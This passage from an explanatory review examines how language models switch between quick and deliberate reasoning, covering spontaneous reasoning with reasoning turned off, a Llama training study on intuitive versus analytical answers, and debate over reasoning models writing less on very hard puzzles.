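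Models differed greatly in how often they reasoned without being asked. Among the 29 smaller models that Ariel and colleagues studied most closely, the share of long answers to school mathematics problems ranged from zero to 100 percent. As a result, in about one in five pairs of models, changing the kind of direct answer used for comparison reversed which model gained more from reasoning. Even when told not to show any working "under any circumstances," models gave long answers a third of the time. The odds of a long answer also rose by 11 percent with each ten-point rise in a question's difficulty. Even with the official reasoning mode turned off, then, models still seem to adjust roughly how often they reason to the difficulty of the question.

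These results weaken experiments that treat "reasoning off" as System 1. If a model does equally well with reasoning on and off, the task may not require reasoning, or the model may have reasoned both times. For instance, Halimeh and colleagues' models counted letters fairly well with reasoning off, perhaps because some of their answers contained written steps. The main shopping test should be less prone to this problem, because models write less reasoning when they can see the options. Hagendorff and colleagues avoided the problem by asking ChatGPT for short answers and confirming that the written reasoning had disappeared.

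Forced answers aren't a pure measure of intuition either. Starting a model's reply for it can change its behavior in other ways, so Ariel and colleagues do not attribute the whole 16-point difference to reasoning. A 16-token limit, like the deadlines and memory tasks in experiments on people, makes deliberation harder but doesn't prove that none took place. It also doesn't show that the processing meets Evans and Stanovich's definition of Type 1.

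A direct answer is even harder to define in conversation. If a model tells the caller in the medicine example, "He must have been getting worse before you noticed," the sentence is both an inference and the reply. Cutting the text off before any reasoning appears would remove the part of the reply worth reading.

### When quick answers do as well or better

A good switch should also skip deliberation when it wastes effort or makes answers worse. For *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) collected 2,000 questions based on ten mental shortcuts known from psychology. GPT-4o wrote an intuitive answer and an analytical answer to each question, and cognitive scientists checked them. The researchers trained some models to prefer the intuitive answers and others to prefer the analytical ones, then tested them on ordinary reasoning problems. The table shows accuracy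 for one training method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Test | Original model | Trained toward intuitive answers | Trained toward analytical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddSub (arithmetic) | 82.5% | 80.8% | 89.9% |
| SingleEq (arithmetic) | 90.7% | 77.2% | 94.4% |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 67.6% | 68.2% | 60.9% |
| SIQA (social common sense) | 71.1% | 72.2% | 67.9% |

Analytical training helped with arithmetic and hurt common sense, while intuitive training did roughly the reverse. But with this method, intuitive training raised scores on the five common-sense tests by only 0.7 to 1.4 points. Most of the difference between the two trained models came from the harm that analytical training did.

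The intuitive answers also weren't especially quick, because Ziabari and colleagues adjusted the two sets of training answers to nearly the same length, about 82 and 84 tokens. They did this to keep models from simply learning to prefer longer answers. The study therefore compares two styles of explanation, one more decisive and the other more cautious. It doesn't directly show what happens when a model answers without writing any reasoning.

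The researchers then combined the two trained models by having both answer and choosing the answer with the lower value of

$$R = w\hat{H} + (1-w)\hat{\sigma}^2$$

*Ĥ* measures how uncertain a model was, on average, about each token it wrote, and *σ̂*² measures how much that uncertainty varied over the answer. Each is relative to the other model's value. The researchers gave the variation more weight by setting *w* below one half. Suppose the intuitive model scores 0.6 for uncertainty and 0.3 for variation, the analytical model scores 0.4 and 0.7, and *w* is 0.3. Then *R* is 0.39 for the intuitive model and 0.61 for the analytical one, so the program picks the intuitive answer.

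This combination did better than the separate models on nearly all the tests, which suggests that a model's own uncertainty can help decide which style to use. However, it saves no time, because both models have to finish before the program can choose. Like Sloman's parallel theory, it settles a disagreement between two answers but doesn't decide in advance whether the slow one is worth producing.

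### Giving up on hard problems

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported that some reasoning models wrote more as puzzles got harder, but past a certain point wrote less, even when they had room to continue. Ordinary language models did better than reasoning models on simple puzzles, reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both failed on the hardest ones.

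*Not an Illusion but a Manifestation* (2025) compares this pattern to people giving up. In 1966 Kahneman and Jackson Beatty measured the pupils of people holding strings of digits in memory. Pupils widen with mental effort, and these widened as the strings grew to six or seven digits, then narrowed when there were too many to remember. According to one theory of motivation, people work harder on a harder task only while success seems possible and worth the effort. On this view, a reasoning model that cuts its reasoning short is also saving effort on a problem it is unlikely to solve.

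The comparison is a hypothesis, and the paper presents it as one. Its main evidence is that two curves have the same shape, and curves that rise and then fall have many causes. One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *N* disks, the shortest solution takes

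$$2^N - 1$$

moves. That is 127 moves for seven disks and 32,767 for fifteen, so a model may fail to write out a long solution even if it understands the method. One critic, Lawsen, attributed many of the failures to limits on length and to other puzzles that had no solution. A later replication found that these flaws explained some of the failures, but that the models still struggled with harder versions.

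The proposal also predicts that computational "rest" might restore a model's performance, as a break helps a tired person. This seems unlikely for a standard model, because its parameters don't change while it answers. A new request starts from the same parameters whether the last one came a second or a week earlier. Starting again with an empty context might help because it removes a long and confused text, but that is not recovery from fatigue.

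De Neys's main formula also doesn't predict giving up. It has no term for the chance of success, so a problem that brings no answer to mind produces the greatest uncertainty and should lead to more deliberation. The alternative formula, which multiplies uncertainty by the strength of both intuitions, would predict less deliberation when those intuitions are weak. But intuitions can also be weak when a problem is solvable but new, so a person or a model following that formula would sometimes give up too soon.
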